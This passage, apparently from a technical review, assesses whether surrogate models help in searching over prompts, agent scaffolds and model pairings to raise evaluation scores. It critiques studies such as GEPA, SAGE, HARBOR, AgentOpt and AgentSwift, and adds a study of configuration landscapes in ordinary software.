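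The best reply to this objection comes from a version of ReElicit that kept its first set of features throughout. After 25 tests, 20 of the scores came from prompts that didn't exist when the model defined those features. This version predicted held-out scores significantly better than the average of the other scores did, so the features contain some real information about how well a prompt will score. Its predictions were less accurate than the full method's, but its final scores were only 0.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

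The predictions are still rough. In Lin and colleagues' example on the sarcasm task, the cross-validated mean squared error fell from 0.061 in the first round to 0.012 in the fifth. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the typical error fell from 25 percentage points to 11. It may have fallen partly because the prompts' scores became more alike as the search went on. An error of 11 points is small enough to help a search avoid very bad prompts, but much too large to rank the good ones, which on this task were probably only a few points apart.

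## The case for searching without a surrogate model

Testing an agent on 89 tasks produces 89 transcripts, but a surrogate model uses only the overall score, such as a 42% pass rate. The transcripts may show, for example, that the agent kept passing the wrong argument to a tool, and a language model that reads them can write an instruction to prevent the mistake. Some researchers therefore have a language model study the failures and rewrite the prompt, without any statistical model of the scores. Others argue that even random search is often good enough.

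Neither approach has to predict the score of an untested configuration. But rewriting a good prompt still assumes some smoothness, because it only makes sense if the new version is likely to keep most of the old one's strengths.

### How GEPA rewrites prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one of the best-known methods of this kind. GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a comparison set, then repeats these steps:

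1. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs it on a few feedback tasks.
2. A language model receives the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any text from the scoring program, such as compiler errors. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks and discards it unless it scores higher than the old one.
4. If the new prompt survives, GEPA tests it on the whole comparison set and adds it to the pool.

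At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set. To pick a prompt in step 1, it looks at scores on individual tasks. Suppose the pool holds three prompts:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% |
| B | fail | fail | fail | pass | 25% |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% |

GEPA ignores C, because A passes every task that C passes and one more. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each scores best. A surrogate fitted to the averages would rank B last, although B is the only prompt that passes task 4. If task 4 is the dangerous one, an evaluator would want to keep B.

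With this selection rule, GEPA raised the average score on four tasks with Qwen3 8B by 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always rewriting the best prompt so far raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1. In one search that always rewrote the best prompt, the first rewrite helped and none of the later ones did. This suggests that the space has several separate peaks and that it helps to start from more than one place.

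GEPA also outscored MIPROv2, which uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator as its surrogate. Across six tasks, GEPA averaged 54.9 to MIPROv2's 47.8 on Qwen3 8B, and 65.2 to 58.7 on GPT-4.1 Mini. But MIPROv2 chooses from instructions and examples that it collects at the start, while GEPA keeps writing new prompts in response to errors. The gap could come entirely from GEPA's having better prompts to choose from, so it doesn't show that the surrogate was useless.

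Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Sclar and colleagues found that one format's advantage over another barely carried over between models. Detailed instructions for a task seem to transfer much better.

However, GEPA needs many task runs. Its searches on Qwen3 8B used 3,936 on average, or about 44 passes through an 89-task suite. Most of these runs were used to compare prompts, which is where a surrogate might save effort.

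### Why random search can be enough

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, give the standard argument for random search. If a share v of the space is good enough, the chance that T random tests include at least one good configuration is

1 − (1 − v)ᵀ.

If 30 configurations are chosen at random and tested, the chance that at least one is good enough is 79% when 5% of all configurations are good enough, and 26% when 1% are. For a given percentage of good enough configurations, the chance doesn't depend on the number of settings.

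Random search does especially well when only a few settings matter. In the running example, suppose the score depends only on the template and the kind of scaffold, which have 8 × 3 = 24 combinations. If each combination is equally likely to come up, 30 random tests have a 72% chance of including the best one, however many irrelevant settings there are. A grid wastes tests on irrelevant settings. If only one of two settings matters, nine tests on a three-by-three grid try only three values of that setting, while nine random tests can try nine.

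Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search by tuning seven settings of a neural network on eight image-classification datasets. Eight random trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials. Between one and four settings mattered on each dataset, and these differed between datasets, so nobody could have designed a good grid in advance.

Bergstra and Bengio show that random search beats a grid, but they present it as a baseline for adaptive methods, not a replacement for them. To find out which settings mattered, they fitted a Gaussian process to about 70 trials of these seven settings for each dataset and compared its lengthscales. A surrogate can do the same during a search by learning long lengthscales for the irrelevant settings. With only 30 noisy tests, though, it may not find out which settings matter, and random search then does nearly as well.

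Elicitation is a hard case for random search because the goal is to find one of the highest-scoring configurations. Thirty random tests have only a 3% chance of including one of the 20 best among the 20,280 configurations. A language model that proposes sensible configurations can improve these odds by raising v, the share of candidates that are good.

### Feedback that doesn't behave like a gradient

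Some rewriting methods treat a language model's feedback as a "textual gradient". In neural network training, the gradient gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. In these methods, a language model instead describes how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and finally rewrites the prompt. If this worked like a real gradient, it would reliably show how to improve the prompt, and the search would have little need for a surrogate.

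Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the gradient analogy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. Real gradients would train the model towards those wrong answers, but none of 24 comparisons showed a significant fall in test accuracy. Half of the comparisons had 30 runs with each kind of data and a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. The other half had five runs with each kind and only a 12% chance, so they are weak evidence.

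They also tested for overfitting by training on the same 30 questions for ten passes. With real gradients, accuracy on those questions should keep rising, but it stayed about where it was after the first pass. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the prompts didn't learn to reproduce them.

Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly leads to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within the length limit. One of their best prompts for the logic puzzles contained false advice. A critic model had wrongly marked an answer of "unknown" as incorrect, and the resulting prompt claimed that every puzzle has a definite answer, although "unknown" is sometimes right. The claim raised the score because the model answered "unknown" too often.

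A further experiment on these puzzles varied how many new prompts the search tested at each step before keeping the best. Testing five did significantly better than accepting every rewrite untested, but testing one and rejecting it if it was worse did not. The gain came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

These results weaken the idea that reading the errors gives the search a direction, but they don't show that the errors are useless. On the logic puzzles and the arithmetic, prompts written from feedback beat prompts that the model had improved without any data. If the search mostly works by drawing candidates and keeping the best, a surrogate could help by choosing which candidates to test.

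### How quickly prompt scores stop being correlated

*SAGE* treats prompt optimization as a search that can only observe noisy scores, and measures how quickly those scores stop being correlated as prompts grow less alike. It uses the semivariogram, a tool from geostatistics. If prompts i and j have accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, then

γ(d) = average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² / 2 over pairs at distance d.

Two prompts that score 70% and 76%, for example, contribute 18 squared points. For unrelated scores, the average squared difference is twice the variance, so halving it gives the variance itself. The researchers then fit the curve

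γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a)).

It has three parts:

- **Noise.** c₀, which geostatisticians call the nugget, is the variance that remains between prompts at almost no distance. It includes chance differences and the effects of changes too small for the distance to register.
- **Total variance.** c₀ + c₁, the sill, is the level that the curve approaches at long distances. c₁ by itself is the spatially structured variance, the part that a surrogate could predict from neighbouring prompts.
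- **Range.** a determines how quickly the curve rises. In the structured part, two prompts at distance d have a correlation of e^(−d/a), which is 0.37 at distance a and 0.05 at three times that distance.

The distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The three tasks are writing financial formulas, labelling entities in financial text (FiNER), and AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent calls the interfaces of simulated apps. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the fitted total variances.

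| Task | Prompts | Range | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation at 0.1 | Correlation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 5.9 points | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 7.2 points | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Entity recognition | 96 | 0.663 | 4.4 points | 0.86 | 0.64 |

A Gaussian process could use these correlations directly. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so e^(−d/a) is the squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of √a. The three lengthscales are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.81.

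The formula for one tested neighbour implies that a noise-free neighbour with correlation ρ explains a share ρ² of the structured variance. At distance 0.1, this share is 0.56² = 31% on the financial formulas and 0.86² = 74% on entity recognition. At distance 0.3, the shares fall to 3% and 41%.

More neighbours help, but the information they provide partly overlaps. Five tested prompts, each 0.1 from the candidate and from one another, would explain 48% on the formulas and 83% on entity recognition. A surrogate should therefore be quite useful on entity recognition and moderately useful on the other two tasks, but only near tested prompts.

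However, the sample includes only prompts that entered the pool of top scorers during a search. Small edits that ruined a prompt would usually be missing, so sudden drops may be more common in the space as a whole than in the sample. Agrawal and colleagues found such a drop by running GEPA in reverse. Adding irrelevant trivia to a prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a set of competition maths problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the format instructions instead of giving its answer.

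The distance also barely changes with formatting, so the nugget would include any effect of a format change. Sclar and colleagues' results on formats are therefore compatible with a long correlation range for meaning. *SAGE* doesn't report the nugget separately, but it could be large on AppWorld, which has only 90 training tasks. At an accuracy of 75%, sampling error would account for about two fifths of the total variance.

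### What the optimizer comparison can show

*SAGE* also compares three ways of writing new prompts, none of which uses a surrogate. Residual search gives a language model the best prompt so far and a summary of that prompt's errors. A genetic algorithm also combines pairs of good prompts. The third method, also called SAGE, has agents write and run code to count and diagnose the errors before rewriting the prompt. Each method runs for ten rounds and tests three new prompts per round. The table gives test accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.1 answering the questions.

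| Method | Financial formulas | Entity recognition | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| MIPROv2 | 69.5% | 72.3% | – |
| GEPA | 71.5% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| ACE | 85.0% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Residual search | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 85.5% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| SAGE | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

MIPROv2, the only method here with a surrogate, did worst of the optimizers on both tasks where it has a score. But its scores and GEPA's seem to come from another paper. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores within 0.1 points of these for no optimization, MIPROv2 and GEPA, from experiments based on DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for the three new methods.

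The budgets also differed. Zhang and colleagues' GEPA search on AppWorld used 1,434 task runs, while testing thirty new prompts on 90 training tasks takes 2,700, before any validation. The table therefore doesn't isolate the value of a surrogate, because the rewriting model, the budget and the kind of prompt all changed at once.

Zhang and colleagues' own comparison is fairer to MIPROv2. Their method, ACE, keeps a growing list of lessons and edits individual entries, and it used DeepSeek-V3.1 for every role. On the financial formulas, ACE scored 85.5% and MIPROv2 69.5%, a gap far larger than chance would produce on 200 questions. This is probably the best evidence here that generating good candidates matters more than choosing cleverly among them. A surrogate can't find a detailed list of lessons if none of its candidates contains one.

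*SAGE* reports that ruggedness didn't predict which method would win. The financial formulas and AppWorld have almost the same range, but the agents won on the first and the genetic algorithm won on the second. The paper suggests that the type of error matters more, because code-based diagnosis helps with mistakes that build on one another. But the winners led the runners-up by only 1.0 and 0.6 points, on 200 and 168 test items. Those leads are smaller than the standard errors of the individual scores, which are about 2.4 and 3.1 points, so neither task has a clear winner that ruggedness could have predicted.

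The researchers also ran SAGE on a mental-health chatbot for eight rounds of live testing, scoring each prompt by the share of users who returned the next day. Multiplying the measured gains of the winning prompts gives a total improvement of 29.4%, but this is too high because prompts often win noisy comparisons partly by luck. To correct for this, the researchers shrank each measured gain y toward a mean m with the formula m + w(y − m). A Gaussian process applies the same formula to a configuration it has already tested. The correction reduced a first-round gain from 5.9% to 1.6% and the total to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A search that chooses its tests without a surrogate may still need a statistical model to estimate how good its result is.

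### A language model that already knows good settings

For numerical and categorical settings, a language model can draw on what it learned in training about which values usually work. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 read the results of each test and proposed changes, and the search kept a change only if it raised the validation score. On eight settings for LoRA fine-tuning, the search reached an average test accuracy of 92.4% with about nine training runs. The tree-structured Parzen estimator reached 92.2% and random search 92.1%, each with 20 runs.

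The standard error on the 872 test items is 0.9 points, so the three methods are tied on accuracy, and the language model's advantage is that it needed fewer runs. Most of its improvement came in the first round, when it applied standard advice such as raising the learning rate.

In tuning 16 settings for an image classifier, 60% of the configurations from random search failed completely, compared with a third of SMAC's and none of the language model's. Li also found that more elaborate rules for accepting changes didn't help. These are well-documented tuning problems, though, and a language model may know much less about a new scaffold.

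### Language models as surrogates

A language model can act as the surrogate instead of proposing configurations. The evaluator lists the tested configurations with their scores and asks the model to predict the score of an untested one. This requires no kernel, and the model can use anything it has learned about the settings.

Lei and Cooper (2026) found in *Elicitation Matters* that such predictions depend heavily on how they are requested. They gave several models a few points from a simple curve, such as a straight line or a bell curve, and asked for values elsewhere. Naming the right family of curves improved the predictions, and naming a wrong one made them worse.

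When a model gave all the values in one reply, it based each value on the ones before. The resulting curve was more consistent with itself but matched the observed points less closely than the curve from asking for each value separately.

The uncertainty estimates were often poor too. A useful surrogate should be least certain where the data allow the most possibilities, but with a neutral prompt the models' uncertainty often had little relation to how many possibilities remained, or was even lower where there were more. Warning the models that the data didn't determine a unique curve improved the estimates when the researchers asked for one value at a time, but helped much less when they asked for all the values together.

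The language models could also give different answers when the same data arrived in a different order, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel makes the same predictions in any order. As more points arrived, the language models' confidence often fell before it recovered.

When Lei and Cooper used the predictions to guide Bayesian optimization, these differences changed which points the search tested and how well it did. An evaluator who replaces the Gaussian process with a language model must therefore choose a second prompt, with no obvious way to check that choice with 30 tests. But Lei and Cooper asked the models for quick numerical answers without step-by-step reasoning, and the models' knowledge was of little use on the curves. Language models might be better suited to predicting how a scaffold will perform from its description.

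### Testing a surrogate on the same proposals

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using a surrogate to choose the tests. ReElicit's ablation comes close, but the random targets that lowered the score by 0.7 points also changed the prompts that the language model wrote.

*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that use language models to generate protein sequences, quantum circuits and answers to a customer question. One method tested the outputs as they were generated. Another generated 1,000 candidates first and used a Gaussian process to choose which to test, and it found good solutions in fewer tests than the first.

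However, the score for each customer answer was its similarity to a hidden answer, measured with an embedding model, and the Gaussian process used embeddings from the same model. This makes the score unusually easy to predict. Menet and colleagues also didn't test prompts for agents.

A direct experiment on prompts could give every search the same rewriting model, transcripts and scoring. In each of six rounds, the model would write 15 new prompts and the evaluator would test five, for a total of 30 tests. The searches would differ only in who picks the five:

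- a random draw,
- a Gaussian process fitted to the scores so far,
- the language model itself.

The evaluator would then retest each search's best prompt on new tasks, because the highest of 30 noisy scores is partly luck.

The effect may be small and therefore hard to detect. If final scores have a standard deviation of three points across repeated searches, detecting a one-point difference between two of the methods with 80% probability takes about 141 searches with each method. That is 8,460 tests, or 16 years at Sengupta and Wang's limit of ten tests a week. The full experiment is therefore realistic only on tasks as quick to run as those used for ReElicit.

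For slow agent tasks, an evaluator could test a fixed pool of 300 prompts once, which would take 30 weeks, and then simulate thousands of searches over the recorded scores. The simulations would measure how well each method chooses from the same candidates, but would miss any benefit from writing new prompts in response to the results, which is the main advantage GEPA and SAGE are designed to exploit.

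## How surrogates fare on scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning recipes

Experiments on prompts don't show whether surrogates work for the rest of a configuration. Scaffolds and tools consist largely of switches, which are easy for a surrogate to model if main effects dominate. But if most of the variation comes from interactions among several switches, 30 noisy tests provide very little information about the untested combinations.

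### HARBOR's flags and kernel

Sengupta and Wang tested a surrogate directly on an agent's scaffold. Their agent, codex-py, is a Python version of OpenAI's Codex coding agent. It ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and the test was the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of its roughly 40 settings, nine flags are central to the experiment:

- a cache of earlier tool results,
- a memory of hints from earlier sessions,
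- compression of older parts of the conversation,
- a library of earlier attempts that the agent can use as examples,
- a predictor of the next tool call,
- a self-evaluation gate, in which a second model call reviews the answer and may rewrite it,
- ACON, which replaces long tool outputs with summaries,
- Reflexion, which stores a short lesson after a failed task,
- PASTE, which runs predicted tool calls in advance.

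Their search method, HARBOR, sorts the flags into blocks such as caching, memory and compression. Its kernel is

k(c, c′) = Σᵢ aᵢ² Kᵢ(c, c′) + b² Σᵢ<ⱼ Kᵢ(c, c′) Kⱼ(c, c′).

Kᵢ compares two configurations' settings in block i, and aᵢ is the scale of that block's own effect. The second sum describes interactions between pairs of blocks. All pairs share the scale b, so six blocks need seven scales instead of 21. One prior pulls b towards zero, so HARBOR starts by assuming that interactions between blocks are weak. Another makes the surrogate treat each flag as irrelevant until the data suggest otherwise.

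### Four rounds of manual tuning

Before running HARBOR, the team tuned the agent by hand in four rounds, A to D. In each round they added a few improvements, mostly from published papers, and tested them. They report these scores on the full suite:

| Configuration | Flags on | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 15 of 89 |
| Round B | The first five | 17 of 89 |
| Round C | Round B and the self-evaluation gate | 13 of 89 |
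| Round D | Round B, ACON, Reflexion and PASTE | 12 of 89 |

Sengupta and Wang conclude that adding published techniques to a small model made it worse. The scores alone are weak evidence for this. They put the 90% margin on one score at three passes either way, but the formula they cite gives about six. They also report that D passed two tasks that B had failed, so from the totals it must have failed seven that B had passed. If the two configurations were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time. (The paper counts nine lost tasks, which doesn't fit the totals. With nine, the figure would be 7%.)

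The logs are more convincing because they show that in round C, most of the self-evaluation gate's revisions turned a passing answer into a failing one. A similar gate produced gains with Claude Sonnet, according to its developers, so a gate's effect may depend on the model.

Sengupta and Wang included pairs of blocks in the kernel because of a harmful interaction in round D, where ACON summarized 171 tool outputs before they reached the cache. They never measured it as an interaction, though. ACON alone could have caused the damage, since it also replaces the output that the model reads on its next turn, and they list no configuration with ACON on and the cache off that would separate the two explanations. In a later run, the cache answered only 4.3% of the lookups it could have answered, which limits the harm that could have come through the cache.

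### Flags that never fired

Several enabled flags had no effect. Terminal-Bench runs each task in its own container and deletes the container's storage afterwards, so the agent wrote Reflexion's lessons but never read any. PASTE learned to predict tool calls, but the agent's code never called it to get a prediction. Compression starts only after at least five turns, so it has no effect on a short task.

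These flags are conditional parameters, and it is hard to tell before a run whether they will be active. An evaluator knows in advance that a single call has no step limit, but whether compression is active depends on how long the agent works, and whether PASTE was active depended on a bug that nobody had noticed.

HARBOR finds silent flags, which do nothing when turned on, by counting events such as cache hits or retrieved lessons. If a flag's count averages near zero over three evaluations with the flag on, HARBOR removes it from the search. In one complete run, it found six silent flags. A table of every combination of ten on/off flags has 1,024 rows. If six of the flags do nothing, the table contains only 16 distinct configurations, each repeated 64 times.

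A surrogate without this information treats copies of one configuration as different and attributes the noise between them to the flags. That seems to have happened in the same run. The estimated scales were 0.143 for caching, 0.106 for prediction and 0.009 for interactions between blocks. But two of the silent flags were the ones for predicting tool calls, so the second-largest estimate was for something the run never did. Each of the 19 evaluations used only eight tasks, which gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The small estimate for interactions is also weak evidence that main effects dominate, because the fitting procedure penalized interactions much more heavily and would have made their estimate small anyway.

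This run returned a configuration with five flags on, four of them silent. That configuration passed two of the eight tasks, and three configurations with entirely different flags reached the same score.

Removing silent flags makes the search easier, but it could exclude a useful configuration. The memory flags might have helped once they worked, and Sengupta and Wang later changed the storage so that information survives between tasks. An evaluator who wants the highest score should repair a silent flag before removing it. A flag that rarely fires may also determine the result on the one hard task that matters.

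Memory features create another problem, because they have nothing to draw on in the first session. HARBOR estimates the score that a configuration would reach with a full memory as

(observed score − (1 − w) × baseline score) / w,

where w is the estimated share of the warm-up that is complete. With w at 0.5 and a baseline of 15, observed scores of 14 and 19 become 13 and 23. The correction removes a bias but doubles the noise.

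### Five chosen configurations

HARBOR proposed five configurations for the full suite, each with two flags on.

| Flags on | Flags known to have fired | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, compression | Compression | 17 |
| Compression, earlier attempts | Compression | 14 |
| Tool prediction, earlier attempts | None | 15 |
| Memory, earlier attempts | None | 19 |
| Cache, compression | Both | 18 |

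The five scores have a mean of 16.6 passes and a standard deviation of 2.1. If the configurations were equally good, the binomial formula would predict a standard deviation of 3.7, or about 3.0 if randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance, as in Miller's example. The scores vary no more than they would by chance, so they are no reason to prefer one configuration over the others.

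The silent flags also made some of these tests accidental repeats. The third and fourth configurations were effectively the baseline, so the same agent ran three times and scored 15, 15 and 19. Sengupta and Wang call the 19 a lucky draw. The first two configurations, which scored 17 and 14, may both have been compression alone. Scores can therefore differ by three or four passes with no real difference in the scaffold, and round B beat the baseline by only two.

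The paper mainly compares HARBOR's first choice, with 17 passes, to round D, with 12. HARBOR started from the logs of the manual rounds, which already contained evidence against the flags added in round D. Its choices averaged 1.6 more passes than the baseline. There is no clear sign that the search found helpful flags, though it may have avoided harmful ones.

### The 81 tasks that some configuration passed

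Across all the configurations they ran, at least one passed 81 of the 89 tasks. Sengupta and Wang treat the gap between 81 and the best single score of 17 as a measure of what better configuration search could achieve. But repeated attempts with a single configuration also pass more tasks in total than one attempt does. If every task had an 18% chance of success on each run, the share passed at least once in 12 runs would be

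1 − 0.82¹² = 0.91,

or 81 tasks, without any difference between configurations.

Tasks differ in difficulty, so reaching 81 through repeated runs alone would take more than 12 runs. Suppose the tasks' chances of being passed in a single run follow a beta distribution with a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 16 points. After 28 runs, the expected number of tasks passed at least once is 75. Sengupta and Wang describe seven configurations per round, or 28 over four rounds, but they don't say how many runs went into the 81. Running the baseline equally often and counting the tasks it passes at least once would show how much of the gap is due to configuration.

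### The model that ran was linear

HARBOR is designed to use a Gaussian process with Matérn kernels, which resemble the squared exponential but allow rougher functions. The version Sengupta and Wang tested instead used ridge regression with a linear kernel. They disclose this and argue that the two kernels are equivalent for on/off flags because the Matérn correlation decreases linearly with the number of flags that differ.

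It doesn't, except when a block has only one flag. The Matérn correlation is

(1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) e^(−√5 r),

where r is the distance divided by the lengthscale. With flags coded as −1 and 1, two configurations that differ in h flags are 2√h apart. With a lengthscale of 2, the correlations for h = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.21. The steps are 0.48, 0.21 and 0.11, whereas a straight line would have equal steps.

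The difference affects which interactions the surrogate can learn. Under this Matérn kernel, main effects account for 70% of the expected variation in a block of three flags, two-way interactions for 26% and the three-way interaction for 4%. Under the linear kernel, main effects account for all of it. The tested version could still represent an interaction between ACON and the cache if they are in different blocks, but not one between two flags in the same block. HARBOR's results are therefore evidence about a mostly additive regression and provide little evidence about the Gaussian process in its design.

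### Choosing a model for each role

A complete table of scores shows interactions much more clearly. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) includes one for an agent with two roles. A planner receives a question from HotpotQA and can pass it to a solver that has search tools. The team tried nine models in each role and ran all 81 pairs on 199 questions. An evaluator testing one model would fix it in one role but could still choose the model for the other.

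| Planner | Solver: Claude Opus 4.6 | Solver: gpt-oss-120b | Solver: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 74.3% | 68.7% | 32.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6% | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 32.0% | 31.8% |

Opus is the strongest model on its own but the worst planner on average. It tends to answer from memory without calling the solver, and in seven of its nine pairings the solver never ran. The choice of solver was therefore another conditional parameter, because it mattered only if Opus called the solver, which was known only at run time.

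The planner's main effect accounts for about 61% of the variance across all 81 scores, and the solver's for about 24%. The remaining 16% is interaction and noise, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Sampling 199 questions would produce a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so at least about two thirds of this remaining variance is probably real interaction. The clearest case is Haiku as a solver, which scores 27% with one planner and 64% with another.

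Main effects are still a good guide to the best pair. Adding each planner's average effect to each solver's selects Claude 3 Haiku with Opus, which scored 73.3%. The best pair, Ministral with Opus, scored 74.3%.

However, neighbouring pairs don't have very similar scores. Scores correlate at 0.56 between pairs that differ only in the solver and at 0.14 between pairs that differ only in the planner. Yet the table has a single peak, because every pair except the best can be improved by changing only the planner or only the solver. The space therefore looks fairly rugged by its correlations but is easy to search. Hill climbing in AgentOpt found the best pair in only 52% of searches, presumably because it didn't try every possible change.

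### Surrogates on the AgentOpt tables

Hua and colleagues also simulated searches over the recorded results, with 50 random seeds for each method. At first sight, Bayesian optimization did better than random search on three of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Possible choices | Random search | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 68.6% | 72.4% |
| BFCL (multi-turn tool calls) | 9 | 67.1% | 69.3% |
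| HotpotQA | 81 | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| MathQA | 81 | 98.2% | 95.4% |

On GPQA and BFCL, however, Bayesian optimization tested five of the nine models and random search only three. Five models drawn at random from the published scores would reach 72.6% on GPQA and 69.7% on BFCL on average. The surrogate's whole advantage on these two benchmarks came from the extra tests, as one would expect, since nine unrelated model names give it nothing to generalize from.

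The other two comparisons are fairer because each method tested about 20 pairs. The surrogate gained a point on HotpotQA and lost almost three on MathQA, where one model answers and another criticizes. It averaged 95.4% on MathQA, while all nine pairs with Opus as the answering model scored at least 95.95%, so it often missed all nine. A surrogate that had learned the main effects should have found them easily, which suggests a problem with how AgentOpt encodes the choices or picks its tests.

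MathQA also has a strong interaction between the answering model and the critic. Changing the critic moves the score by 2.9 points when Opus answers, but by at least 30 when the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku does.

The most consistent method kept a separate upper confidence bound for each pair, with no surrogate across pairs. It tested the most promising pair on a few more questions and stopped testing pairs that did badly. With a fifth of the evaluations in the full table, it reached 73.5% on HotpotQA and 98.4% on MathQA. A version that also predicted missing results from patterns across pairs and questions reached 65.3% and 91.9%. Asking a language model to propose the best pair worked on GPQA but scored 34.1% on HotpotQA, where the models' reputations are misleading.

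*MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025) describes each model to the surrogate by numerical features of its abilities and costs, not just by name, so a team of agents becomes a point in a continuous space. One Gaussian process predicts accuracy and another predicts cost. The acquisition function picks an ideal team, and MALBO replaces each ideal member with a real model. The guided phase cut the average cost by over 45% compared with the initial random search, while average performance stayed about the same. Cost depends largely on published prices, so it is much easier to predict than accuracy. The result is therefore not very encouraging for an evaluator who wants the highest score.

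### Predicting the score of a whole agent

In *AgentSwift*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate for agents made of four parts, a workflow, a memory, a way of using tools and a planning method. They began with a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of choices for different parts occurs at least once. With five options per part, 25 of the 625 possible combinations can cover every pair. This shows whether any two choices work badly together, but one noisy test per pair gives only a rough estimate of the interaction.

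The team then used a Gaussian process with a Hamming kernel to choose further agents to test, half for high predicted scores and half for low ones. They used it only to collect varied data. The surrogate that guided the search was a 7-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 80% of 220 scored agents to predict a score from the description of an agent and its task.

On held-out agents, this model explained 81% to 83% of the variance, compared with 48% for GPT-4o given a few scored examples. Its ranking had a 0.90 correlation with the true one. But the test set had only 22 agents. The data also covered several benchmarks, so part of the accuracy may come from predicting which benchmarks are hard, which doesn't help in choosing between agents for one task.

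A test on a benchmark left out of the training data is closer to an evaluator's situation. After 30 scored examples, the model explained only 5% of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.45 and a typical error of 13 percentage points. The model could help discard poor agents, but it couldn't identify the best of several good ones.

The full search still found better agents than four other search methods on all seven benchmarks, with each search limited to 60 tested agents. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, it scored 80.6%, and the best competitor scored 70.1%. The limit doesn't seem to include the 220 agents scored beforehand, so the surrogate reduces testing only if it is reused many times. AgentSwift also has its own ways of writing new parts, and removing any one of them lowered the ALFWorld score by three to seven points, so the surrogate alone doesn't explain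 its lead.

### Ruggedness in configurable software

Ordinary software has far larger tables of this kind. For *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, Huang, Mao and Li (2024) spent six months measuring 86 million configurations of the LLVM compiler, the Apache web server and the SQLite database. They varied 15 to 20 options under 32 workloads and ran each configuration ten times. The scores were speeds, such as the number of requests Apache handled per second.

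The team had already dropped options without a significant effect, but only four or five of the remaining options per system had a sizeable average effect. Yet even configurations one change apart had weakly correlated speeds. Between 2.6% and 4.2% of all configurations were local optima, meaning that no single change improved them, compared with 4.8% in a completely random landscape with 20 neighbours per configuration.

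Measurement noise could account for part of this. One LLVM option helped in 49.6% of the 524,288 settings of the other options and hurt in 50.4%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the option's effect depends on context, but noise would produce the same split if the option had no effect at all. But noise can't easily explain all the local optima. If four switches had strong additive effects and the other 16 had none, a configuration would be a local optimum only if it had the best value of all four (a 1/16 chance) and happened to measure better than the 16 neighbours that differ from it in one of the other switches (a 1/17 chance). About 0.4% of configurations would meet both conditions.

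Huang and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network on 1% of each table, or about 17,000 configurations for an LLVM workload. On the rest, the two models explained 53% and 55% of the variance on average. The 1,000 LLVM configurations with the best predictions included only 4% to 7% of the true top 1,000. Both models also underestimated the fastest configurations, where errors matter most in a search for the maximum.

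The influence of each option carried over well between workloads, with median rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.85, but the top 1% of configurations for two workloads hardly overlapped. If agents behave similarly, tests on one benchmark would show which settings are worth tuning on another, but finding the best configuration would take a new search.

These results may not extend far to agents, because even other software can have a very different landscape. In *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (Ye, Liang and colleagues, 2026), only 0.003% of configurations in a complete table for LLVM are local optima, almost a thousandth of the share in the other study, which used different options and workloads. Across nine systems and 93 workloads, neither the programming language nor the type of application consistently predicted the shape of the landscape. Options that control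 a program's main function affected ruggedness more than options that control memory or processor use. By analogy, the type of scaffold might affect ruggedness more than the step limit, but nobody has tested this on agents in the same way.

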